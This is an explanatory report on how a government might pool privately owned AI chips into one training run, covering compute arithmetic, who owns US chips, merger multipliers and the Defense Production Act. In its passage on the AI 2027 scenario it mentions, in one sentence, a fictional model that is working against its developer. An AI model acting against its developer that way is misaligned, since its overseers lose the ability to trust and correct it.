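# Pooling a nation's privately held AI chips into one state training effort

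## What pooling a country's AI chips would involve

In debates about AI policy, pooling means bringing AI chips with different owners and locations under one authority for a single AI project. People usually discuss it as something a government might do in a hurry to get the most capable AI model it can, in a country that already has millions of suitable chips, most of them owned by private companies. The size of the model that the state could train depends not only on the total number of chips, but also on whether the law lets the state take them, on the cables between them and on how training works.

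Much of the discussion uses the name "AI Manhattan Project", after the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AI its top recommendation. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that the US government would start such a project, and that the project would consolidate the private sector's AI resources and spend about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak (0.4 and 0.8 per cent). Pooling refers only to the consolidation, which a government could attempt without that level of spending.

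### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, but Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend do the same job. These chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with twice the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the conversion on the makers' specifications for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion of these operations per second.

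The H100e unit measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H800 counts as one full H100e in a national total because it has the same peak speed as the H100. But it has worse memory and slower connections to other chips, so Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that developers get less work out of it.

A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one job. A training run is a job that uses a cluster to produce a model, which consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, work out which way each parameter should move to improve the model's answers, and move them all slightly. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times or more. Training runs have become much larger. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale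 Model Training* reports that the first Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, took 8 GPUs and 12 hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took around 16,000 GPUs and two months.

Three kinds of work compete for the chips. In pretraining, the model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to produce more like the better ones. Inference is running the finished model to answer users. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that demand for inference appears to be growing much faster than supply, so a government that took chips for training would be taking them from paying customers.

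### The size of a training run

The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, written FLOP. Four numbers determine it:

run size = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is always well below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or each other. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives a range of 17 to 55 per cent for known runs and uses 30 per cent for its own planning.

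Take a country with 10 million H100e, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, and suppose that all of them work on one model for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30 per cent utilization:

10^7 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP

That is around 1,200 times the 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that Berg and Ho give for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. This calculation uses the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers. Training with 8-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed and therefore the total, and this difference alone can make published estimates for the same stock of chips differ by a factor of two.

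A real run would use less computing than the pooled total, mainly because developers need most of their chips for work other than training the final model. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with all spending on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 per cent and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Three companies are a small sample, and the figures measure dollars rather than operations. But a state that divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2024 would put about a tenth of the example's 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP into the final model, even if it stopped serving customers. It could put a larger share into the final run, but it would then know less about whether the run would work.

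Utilization also tends to fall as clusters grow, because using more chips on one job means moving more data every second. A 2024 Epoch AI study of data movement estimated that, with the chips and methods of the time, moving data starts to take longer than the arithmetic at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a three-month run. The country in the example is just past that point. If training tolerates much larger batches, as one experiment suggested, the same study estimates that the decline begins only around 3 × 10^30 FLOP, so the limit is uncertain.

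Preparation also takes time. Developers usually try their training recipe at intermediate sizes before attempting a run hundreds of times larger than their last one, and those trials happen one after another, however many chips are free. Berg and Ho suggest that such steps are part of why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and staff effort than expected. Running the chips for longer helps only up to a point. Training runs rarely last more than six months, because runs started later with better hardware and methods would overtake them.

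*Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) estimates the largest training run that engineers could have carried out on the GTX 580, a gaming GPU that researchers used in 2012 to train a famous image-recognition model. With 16 million of the chips, at a cost of about $5 billion, they could have completed a run of 10^26 FLOP in three months, which is more compute than was used to train GPT-4. This suggests that enough weak chips can stand in for strong ones, but the simulation assumes ideal conditions and fast links throughout.

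### How many chips share one model

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. Inside a cluster, they split the model itself. Some chips take the early layers and others the later ones, and small groups of chips share the multiplications within a layer. The chips in each group must exchange results after every one or two multiplications, which is possible only over the fastest links.

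Data parallelism puts much less load on the links between chips. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works through its own part of the batch. The replicas then synchronize by exchanging and combining their adjustments, so that they all start the next batch from the same parameters. The training run for Falcon-180B, a large model from 2023, used 4,096 GPUs arranged as 64 replicas of 64 chips each. The replicas do not need to be in the same building, so data parallelism is the natural candidate for joining distant data centres.

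How long synchronization takes depends on the link's bandwidth, which is the number of bits it carries per second, and its latency, which is the time a signal takes to arrive. A lorry full of hard drives has high bandwidth but also high latency, because it carries a lot of data but takes a long time to arrive. Adding fibre increases bandwidth, but spending more does little to reduce latency over long distances, which comes mostly from the time light takes to travel through the glass, about 5 milliseconds for every 1,000 kilometres.

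Bandwidth drops quickly as data travels farther from the chip. Erdil and Besiroglu give 900 gigabytes per second for each H100 exchanging data within its machine, and 100 between machines. Between buildings, bandwidth depends on the cables installed. One set of adjustments to a trillion-parameter model, at 16 bits per parameter, is 16 trillion bits, which would take almost half an hour to send over an office internet connection of 10 gigabits per second. A frontier run might synchronize every few seconds. Pooling chips across buildings would therefore require either far better cables or training methods that synchronize far less often.

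Better cables remove only some of the limits on data parallelism. Adding replicas requires a larger batch to split among them. Beyond a certain size, called the critical batch size, a larger batch hardly improves the model's next step, so the extra replicas are mostly wasted.

RL is easier to spread over many sites than pretraining because most of its computing goes into producing attempts at tasks, which each site can do on its own as long as it periodically receives an updated copy of the model. Epoch AI treats a pretraining-only run as the worst case for spreading work over many sites, and expects that much of the computing in a real project would go to RL and generating synthetic data instead.

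### Three things called pooling

The word covers three different achievements, and a figure that holds for one can be badly wrong for another.

In one sense, pooling means that a single body decides what every chip does. This requires no rewiring. The state could give the country's best cluster to one team, or shut down consumer services to free up machines. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing. They are counting resources under one organization, and they leave open how many of the chips could work on the same model.

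A looser form of pooling is to run many separate jobs under one plan. One site runs experiments, another generates data and a third serves users, so the links between them hardly matter. The state does not need to take over the chips. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission Consortium*, reports that Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others are contributing to the consortium around the Genesis Mission, an American government programme for AI in science. Compute credits are in effect prepaid machine time, so the owners keep their chips. Dividing the work this way could help considerably. If final training runs take only a tenth to a quarter of a developer's research computing, moving the other work elsewhere would free much of the best cluster for the final run.

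The most demanding of the three forms is training one model on all the chips at once. The total of 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP assumes this form, which is the only one whose feasibility depends on the links.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) classifies training runs by how many parties contribute chips and how many sites house them. xAI trained Grok 3 alone at one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 alone across several data centres, which the paper calls distributed training. Volunteers and companies at many sites trained INTELLECT-1 together over the internet, which the paper calls decentralised training. A government that had taken over chips at a hundred sites would be doing distributed training by these definitions, because one body would coordinate the work. Epoch AI, however, uses "decentralized" for both.

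### Why the time matters

Several proposed international agreements would restrict AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of training. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends an agreement that members could leave in extraordinary circumstances. A state that left or cheated would need some time to reach the forbidden capability. This is its breakout time, and the other members would have at most that long to respond. Building a new cluster takes months; even xAI's Colossus, an unusually fast project, took just over four. Chips already running permitted services in data centres need no construction. In a criticism of *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scheme for a US–Chinese pause,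 the AI risk researcher Tom Davidson called such chips "dry tinder", since a state could quickly turn them to forbidden research if the agreement collapsed. This stock would grow if chip-building continued during a pause. In a model with assumed inputs, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) found that two years of continued chip-building cut the time a follower needed to catch up with the halted leader from 12 months to under 6. A national stock of chips is a standing breakout capacity if the state can pool it quickly, but pooling that took a year would give inspectors time to notice.

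### What to ask of each case

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI rents its computing from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Amazon and Google. A government that took over either developer would get the engineers and the models but few of the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that even the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

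The state would need a legal power to take the chips, or to put its own orders ahead of other customers', and the people who keep the chips running. It would also need network links that can carry the traffic. Almost any link will do for separate jobs, but a single pretraining run may need cables that nobody has laid yet.

One developer can use several types of chips, as Anthropic does with Nvidia GPUs, Trainium and TPUs, but giving each type its own jobs is much easier than combining them in one training run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* lists mixed and unreliable machines among the obstacles to training over the internet, along with the difficulty of getting strangers to trust each other and low bandwidth, which it ranks as the most serious.

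The gain from pooling should be measured against the training run that the country's largest developer could have carried out anyway. If that developer already uses a fifth of the national stock of chips, pooling can give it at most five times as much computing power, and slow links and mismatched hardware could reduce that gain.

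## Who holds America's AI chips and what merging them would add

Epoch AI estimates in *AI Chip Sales* that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips worldwide by the end of 2025. The estimate combines company reports, analysts' figures and press coverage, and covers chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Most of the figures for individual chips could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Nvidia's are the most reliable because the company has disclosed shipments of its main products, and those for Amazon's Trainium are the least reliable.

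Some of the chips were still waiting for installation. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take three months to go from sale to service, or about 12 million if they take six.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an analysis of customs records which found that 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. At that share, the country had the equivalent of between 9 and 12 million running H100 chips at the end of 2025. An older survey of large installations, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the share at about 75 per cent and noted that customers can use a data centre in another country through the cloud. The national total therefore includes chips that foreigners rent and leaves out chips that American companies own abroad.

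The stock has probably more than doubled since then. Sales in the last three months of 2025 were about 4 million H100e, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth rate held through 2026, the world total would reach roughly 50 million H100e by the end of the year. About 39 million would be running, including 28 million in the United States. One or two slow quarters would lower the world total by several million.

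### Owners and users

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had the most, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of the world total (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

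Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a technology company as the owner of the chips it controls, even where outside investors own part of the data centre or a lender holds the chips as collateral. A government that wanted to buy or take the chips might have to deal with those investors and lenders too.

The hyperscalers rent chips to customers, supply their own AI laboratories and run products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI can't tell which of these uses takes the most. To see how much computing the leading developers have, it had to estimate use separately from ownership, and published the results in September 2026 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026):

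| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38 per cent of the chips running at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 51 per cent if it takes six. Epoch AI concluded earlier that the five probably used less than half of the total. On these newer figures, that still holds if installation takes three months but narrowly fails if it takes six.

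The quality of the evidence varies by developer. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave almost the same result, 1.64 million H100e. For Anthropic, Epoch AI started from a figure of 1.4 GW in a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI has reasons to bias its estimate of a competitor, and Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42 per cent of OpenAI's, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error. For Google and Meta, it is difficult to separate work on leading models from everything else that the parent company does with its chips.

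Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the remaining chips. Likely users include smaller developers of language models, companies that run models anyone can download, and teams working on video, biology or robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, use a large share of the chips at Google and Meta. Many of these systems have the same design as language models and need the same chips, so a state could use the hardware for training without modifying it.

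### Sites and chip types

No single site holds more than a few per cent of the stock. The campus Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the largest at the end of 2025, with about 470,000 H100e according to Epoch AI. That was 2.4 per cent of all chips sold worldwide, or about 4 per cent of those running in the United States under the three-month assumption. The five largest sites together had about 1.65 million H100e, slightly less than OpenAI was using across all its sites.

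Since then, the largest site has grown about as fast as the national stock. Epoch AI currently lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest, with 1.11 million H100e. Next are OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1.02 million), New Carlisle (818,000), Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta (769,000) and Google's site in Pryor, Oklahoma (637,000). If about 28 million H100e are running in the country, Colossus 2 still has only about 4 per cent of them, and the five sites together have about 16 per cent. Much larger sites are under construction. Meta's Hyperion could reach 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, but the national stock will also have grown by then.

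A single site in Epoch AI's catalogue may not be a single cluster, because Epoch AI counts buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not cables join them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in September 2026 the catalogue covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing. Nobody outside the industry can say how many places hold the rest, or how many a national pool would have to connect.

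The chips vary less by type than by location. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 65 per cent of the world total. Google's TPUs made up almost 4 million, and Google held nearly all of them. Amazon has disclosed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equivalent to about 0.9 million H100e. TPUs are gaining share. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 reached 2 million H100e, half of Google's TPU stock at the end of 2025.

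This mix limits what a merger could do with a single training run. A run that used only Nvidia chips would leave out about a third of the stock, and even the Nvidia chips span several generations with different memory and speed. Google is an exception among the owners because it has millions of its own chips and engineers who train on them every day. Without government involvement, it could increase DeepMind's computing about 2.5-fold by giving it every chip Google owns, but this would sacrifice Google's cloud and advertising businesses.

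### Berg and Ho's national project

Berg and Ho tried to work out in July 2025 how large a training run an American national project could complete by the end of 2027. They began with money. The Apollo programme's peak share of national income, 0.8 per cent, would now be about $244 billion a year. They assumed that 80 per cent of this would go to hardware, for three years, and that each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing every year. An H100 gave about 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar at 16 bits. With a run of 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds), 40 per cent utilization and a doubling for 8-bit arithmetic, the calculation is:

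$244 billion × 0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

Their second calculation used Nvidia's revenue to estimate that the AI training hardware then in the United States was worth about $99 billion, after allowing for wear, and that American buyers would add about $230 billion a year. That would come to around 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, which they converted into a training run of about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the results of the two calculations. It is also close to the roughly 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP that 27 million H100e would produce in 100 days at 8-bit speed and 40 per cent utilization. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 500 times larger than xAI's Grok 3 run, the largest known when they wrote.

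The two budgets are almost equal, so an Apollo-sized project would spend about as much on chips as American companies were going to spend anyway. Epoch AI reports that private investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks has since risen to 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, well above Apollo's share. If the extrapolation to 28 million running H100e is right, the country reaches Berg and Ho's total about a year early. The comparison is inexact because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia's chips, while the newer figure includes TPUs and Trainium. Still, companies have already bought most of the chips that the national project was supposed to buy, so the main thing a government could add now is consolidation.

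Electricity was Berg and Ho's main concern. They considered the hardest case for supplying power, with all 27 million H100e at one site, and estimated that it would need 7.4 GW, compared with the 5.7 GW that New York City uses on average. Power plants of more than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build, but energy companies had already planned 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, on top of what they had planned by 2021. Berg and Ho thought the government could direct those plants to the project for about $8 billion, or supplement sites like Abilene with power from existing plants nearby.

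The estimate of 7.4 GW looks too low. It appears to scale the servers' power draw down to 40 per cent because the chips achieve 40 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed. But a chip waiting for data still uses substantial power, and Epoch AI puts typical average consumption at 60 to 80 per cent of a data centre's capacity. Without that reduction, Berg and Ho's other assumptions give about 18 GW. Colossus 2 has 946 MW for its 1.11 million H100e. At that ratio, 27 million would need 23 GW, though chips shipped in 2027 should be more efficient. A single site of that size would be around twenty times the size of any that exists.

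Pooling existing chips avoids the problem of supplying power, since the chips already have it at their current sites. The main difficulty would instead be the network, which would have to connect dozens of sites.

Berg and Ho also mention that a war, for example over Taiwan, might prompt the project. Such a war could stop Nvidia from delivering the new chips in their forecast, since its main manufacturer is Taiwanese. The government would then have only the chips already in the country, and merging them would be the quickest way left to enlarge the leading project.

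### How much a merger multiplies the leader's computing

Berg and Ho give the factor of four to five for consolidation alone in a footnote. It applies even if the power supply grows no faster than usual, and assumes that the project would spend the same share of its computing on its largest run as before. They don't derive the factor, but it implies that the leading project already had a fifth to a quarter of the computing it would have after the merger.

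With the newer estimates of use, it is possible to calculate the factor directly. OpenAI, the developer with the most computing at the end of 2025, serves as the baseline:

| What the project controls | Million H100e, end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | 1.7 | 1 |
| All of Google's running chips | 4 | 2.3 |
| Computing of the five leading developers | 6.1 | 3.5 |
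| All chips running in the US (six months to install) | 8.6 | 5 |
| All chips running in the US (three months to install) | 11.5 | 6.6 |

So a merger of the five leading developers would have fallen short of Berg and Ho's factor, but a government that took every running chip in the country would have matched or exceeded it. The uncertainty is large, since the last row could be anywhere from 5.3 to 9.2 depending on where OpenAI's computing falls in Epoch AI's range.

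If the state takes everything, the factor is just the country's share of the world's chips divided by the leader's share:

72 per cent ÷ 11 per cent ≈ 6.6

The factor by which a merger would multiply the leading developer's computing falls whenever that developer grows faster than the national stock, as has been happening. OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to grow about fourfold again that year. If OpenAI did, it would end 2026 with about 7 million H100e, or 18 per cent of the 39 million running worldwide, and a merger of all American chips would multiply its computing by about four.

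Epoch AI also gives an example of how the trend could continue, in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and their share grows by a third each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. If the two companies were then equal in size, a pool of every chip in the United States would have less than twice the computing power of either one. Epoch AI calls this example naive, and growth may slow well before then for lack of money or chips. Still, companies can do much of the consolidating themselves by outbidding everyone else.

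Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation would save about a year, based on how fast training runs have grown. At fourfold growth a year, multiplying the leader's compute by four would save 12 months, and multiplying it by 6.6 would save about 16. A factor of 1.8, as in the illustration with two equal companies, would save only about five months. But once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, they can grow only as fast as chipmakers' output allows. If that cut their growth to 2.5-fold a year, the same factor of 1.8 would save nearly eight months, because the leader would need longer to reach that size on its own.

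The gain also comes only once, because a merger leaves no rivals' chips to absorb. After that, the project can grow only by adding new chips.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines such a merger. Its leading American developer is a fictional company called OpenBrain, which has 20 per cent of the world's AI computing. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five trailing companies. These companies have to sell most of their computing to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises to 50 per cent.

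That is a factor of 2.5, smaller than Berg and Ho's, partly because OpenBrain starts with a larger share than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The government also merges the chips of rival AI companies rather than the whole national stock, so many cloud customers keep theirs. OpenBrain's starting share of 20 per cent looks realistic for 2027, when the story takes place, since OpenAI may have about 18 per cent at the end of 2026.

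The purpose of the merger is different too. OpenBrain has found evidence that its most capable model is working against it, and has to fall back on weaker models while its researchers look for a safer design. The country uses the extra computing to help OpenBrain stay ahead of China during this safety work, instead of training the largest possible model at once. A rival government might find it hard to tell the two plans apart, since both begin with the same transfer of chips.

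### Would a merged project be faster?

All of these factors measure computing power, on the assumption that a merged project would use its chips as well as the best private developer does. If it got only half as much progress from each chip, a fourfold increase in computing power would be worth a twofold one, and if it got only a quarter as much, the merger would achieve nothing.

Some organizations plausibly use their chips much better than others. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about a quarter less computing power than Google DeepMind, by Epoch AI's central estimates. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, in which a model carries out many steps of software work by itself. Meta had nearly as much computing power as Anthropic and was spending heavily to catch up. SpaceXAI built some of the largest data centres in the world,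 and in 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The chips were worth more to Anthropic's customers and researchers than to SpaceXAI's own, whatever SpaceXAI's reasons for renting them out.

The developers' computing power differed by less than a factor of three, so this evidence doesn't show whether good management could make up for a factor of four or more. Coding is also only one measure of a developer's success. But the Colossus deal shows that chips can move to a stronger team without a merger and without disrupting how that team works.

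A government merger would have to combine people as well as machines. Each developer has its own software, training methods and plans for the next model, and someone would have to choose among them. Engineers whose approach was rejected might leave. Having rival developers also protects the country against mistakes, because if one of them spends a year on a poor idea, the others probably won't. To keep that protection, a single project would need several teams working on different approaches, which would divide some of the computing power the merger was meant to concentrate.

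Competing developers duplicate a lot of work. Denain and Wu found that most of their research computing goes to experiments and other work besides the final training run. The companies keep most of the results secret. If five companies each use thousands of chips to test the same idea, a merged project could test it once and use the other chips for something else. It could also combine the companies' best unpublished methods in one model. The saving could be large, but nobody outside the companies knows how much of their work overlaps, so it is hard to tell whether it would justify reorganizing them.

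The effect of a delay is easier to quantify. If the leading developer would have quadrupled its computing within a year anyway, a merger that quadruples it at once puts the project a year ahead. Six months of reorganization would use up half of that lead, and a year would use up all of it.

Trial runs matter much more for Berg and Ho's full project than for a simple merger. Their run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 500 times larger than Grok 3's. A cautious team that never scaled up more than tenfold at a time would first need two intermediate runs, at about 4 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^28 FLOP. If each took three months including the analysis, the final run would start six months later. The fourfold increase from a simple merger is about what the leading developers have been attempting every year.

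The biggest drawback of taking all the chips would be losing the services they now provide. OpenAI has around one billion users, and about half of its computing in 2025 went to serving them, according to Epoch AI. Google has said that about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business. Companies that lost access to these services could not simply buy their own chips. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says that chip production is limiting the growth of AI computing and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

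Those customers also help to pay for the next generation of chips. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, or about four times the Apollo-sized budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. It took up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers that lead the construction. If the government shut down the services, it would have to replace much of this money or accept slower growth in the stock of chips. A year later, the merged project might have no more computing power than the leading developer would have had without the merger.

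A narrower merger would avoid most of that damage. If the other four leading developers split their computing between research and customers as evenly as OpenAI does, the government could combine only the research half, about 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, and leave every product running. The merged project would have 3.5 times as much computing for research as OpenAI had, which is most of what Berg and Ho expected from consolidation.

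## Whether the United States government could take the chips

Even the narrower merger would need chips that belong to private companies, and no current American law gives the president a general power to requisition private machines. The law that usually comes up is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. It allows the government to put its orders ahead of those from a company's other customers. The act once also allowed the government to take a company's equipment, but that power expired long ago.

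### What is left of the Defense Production Act

Title II of the original Defense Production Act let the president requisition equipment and materials, or the use of them, when the need was immediate and every other way of getting them on fair terms had failed. The owner had a right to just compensation. This power lapsed on 30 June 1953, and Congress has never restored it. China's mobilization law still contains a similar power. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists only Titles I, III and VII of the original seven as in force. The bill it describes would renumber Title III as Title II, so a future reference to "Title II" may mean purchases and loans.

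The remaining compulsory powers are in Title I. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes two of them. The first lets the government require a company to fill a government order before any other customer's. Agencies do this routinely, including for software. Under Commerce Department regulations, a contractor with such a priority order (a "rated order") must pass the priority on to its suppliers. If the government hired OpenAI to train a model for the military, OpenAI's orders for computing from Microsoft or Oracle could therefore take priority over other customers' orders. This would achieve much of the purpose of a merger while leaving every chip with its owner.

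The other power goes much further, letting the president force a company to accept a contract it doesn't want and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks appropriate. The government used this power to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories during the Korean War, and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that governments have barely used the allocation power since Korea, so courts have said little about its limits.

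According to the Congressional Research Service, the president must also find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the defence need cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controlling the "general distribution" of a material in that market. An order for a few thousand chips would hardly count as that, but an order for all of a large cloud company's chips might. Scarcity would be easy to show while chip production is limiting the growth of AI.

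Title VII gives the government two powers that would help it prepare a pool. One is the power to demand information. The Biden administration used it in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that required companies to report their largest training runs and the location and total computing power of their large clusters. Before deciding whether to take any chips, a government could use the same power to find out where they are, which nobody outside the industry fully knows.

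The other is the power to approve voluntary agreements between competitors. If Google, Amazon and Microsoft met to divide up their computing, they would normally risk prosecution under competition law. Title VII gives them a legal defence if they act under an agreement the government has approved. The president must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* reports that Trump made a finding in these words on 11 June 2026, with munitions and supply chains in mind. A similar finding for AI would let the leading developers share research or divide up work, but none would have to join.

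Most of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times and has let it lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. Trump signed a stopgap budget on 2 September that runs until 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Section 2004 of the stopgap, as published by GovInfo, moves the DPA's expiry to the same day and changes nothing else in the act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated 8 December, would fund the government until 19 March 2027. But the September law wrote the DPA's expiry date into the DPA itself, so a later budget date would not extend the act without a separate provision.

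A longer renewal has broad support in the House, where a committee approved the DPA Modernization Act by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. The bill would extend the DPA to 2031 and limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. No senator had introduced a matching bill by August. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in February that short extensions give members more time to debate amendments. Under the proposed limit, a president could still use Title I by publicly declaring a national emergency, which does not require Congress's approval.

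### One company's chips for 100 days

Suppose a cloud company rents out 2 million H100e and the Defense Department places a rated order for all of them for 100 days. If one training run could use them all at 30 per cent utilization, it would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or roughly 13 times the compute of xAI's Grok 3 run.

The company would normally have ten or fifteen working days to accept or reject the order, depending on the rating. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, it can refuse a buyer who won't meet its usual terms, or an order for a service it doesn't perform. It can also refuse to supply things it makes or buys only for its own use, but if it has sold some of them in the past two years, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. A company that has never rented out its clusters could therefore refuse, while one that rents out half of them would have to accept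 rated orders for that half. By renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, SpaceXAI probably made the whole site subject to rated orders. For chips that companies keep for themselves, the government would need the less tested allocation power.

Every customer without a rated order would lose its place, but other defence customers with orders of equal rank would keep theirs. If the company were Microsoft, OpenAI would be among the displaced customers, so the order could take computing away from the developer the government most wanted to help. The displaced customers could not recover their losses from the company, because the act protects it from claims for damages when it follows an order.

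Customers who lost their cloud service because the government took the chips would probably get nothing from the government. In October 1917 the government requisitioned a steel company's entire 1918 output of steel plate. Omnia, a firm with a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price, sued for its lost profit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract, and owed Omnia nothing. A hospital or start-up with a cloud contract would be in much the same position.

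The government would have to pay the company's normal price. At an illustrative $2 for each H100e-hour, the bill would be:

2 million × 2,400 hours × $2 = $9.6 billion

A priority order comes with no funding, so the Defense Department would have to find this money in its budget or ask Congress for it. By comparison, Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for all uses of the act since fiscal year 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service.

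A company that objected would probably comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The judge probably wouldn't dispute that the military needs AI, since the statute leaves that decision to the president. The size of the order would be easier to attack. The company could argue that taking the whole queue is really an allocation, for which the president had not made the necessary findings. It could also argue that the government was demanding something the company doesn't sell, such as rebuilding its network so that every chip could work on one model. If the judge left the order in force while the case continued, the training run could be over before the final ruling.

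### Buying chips under the act

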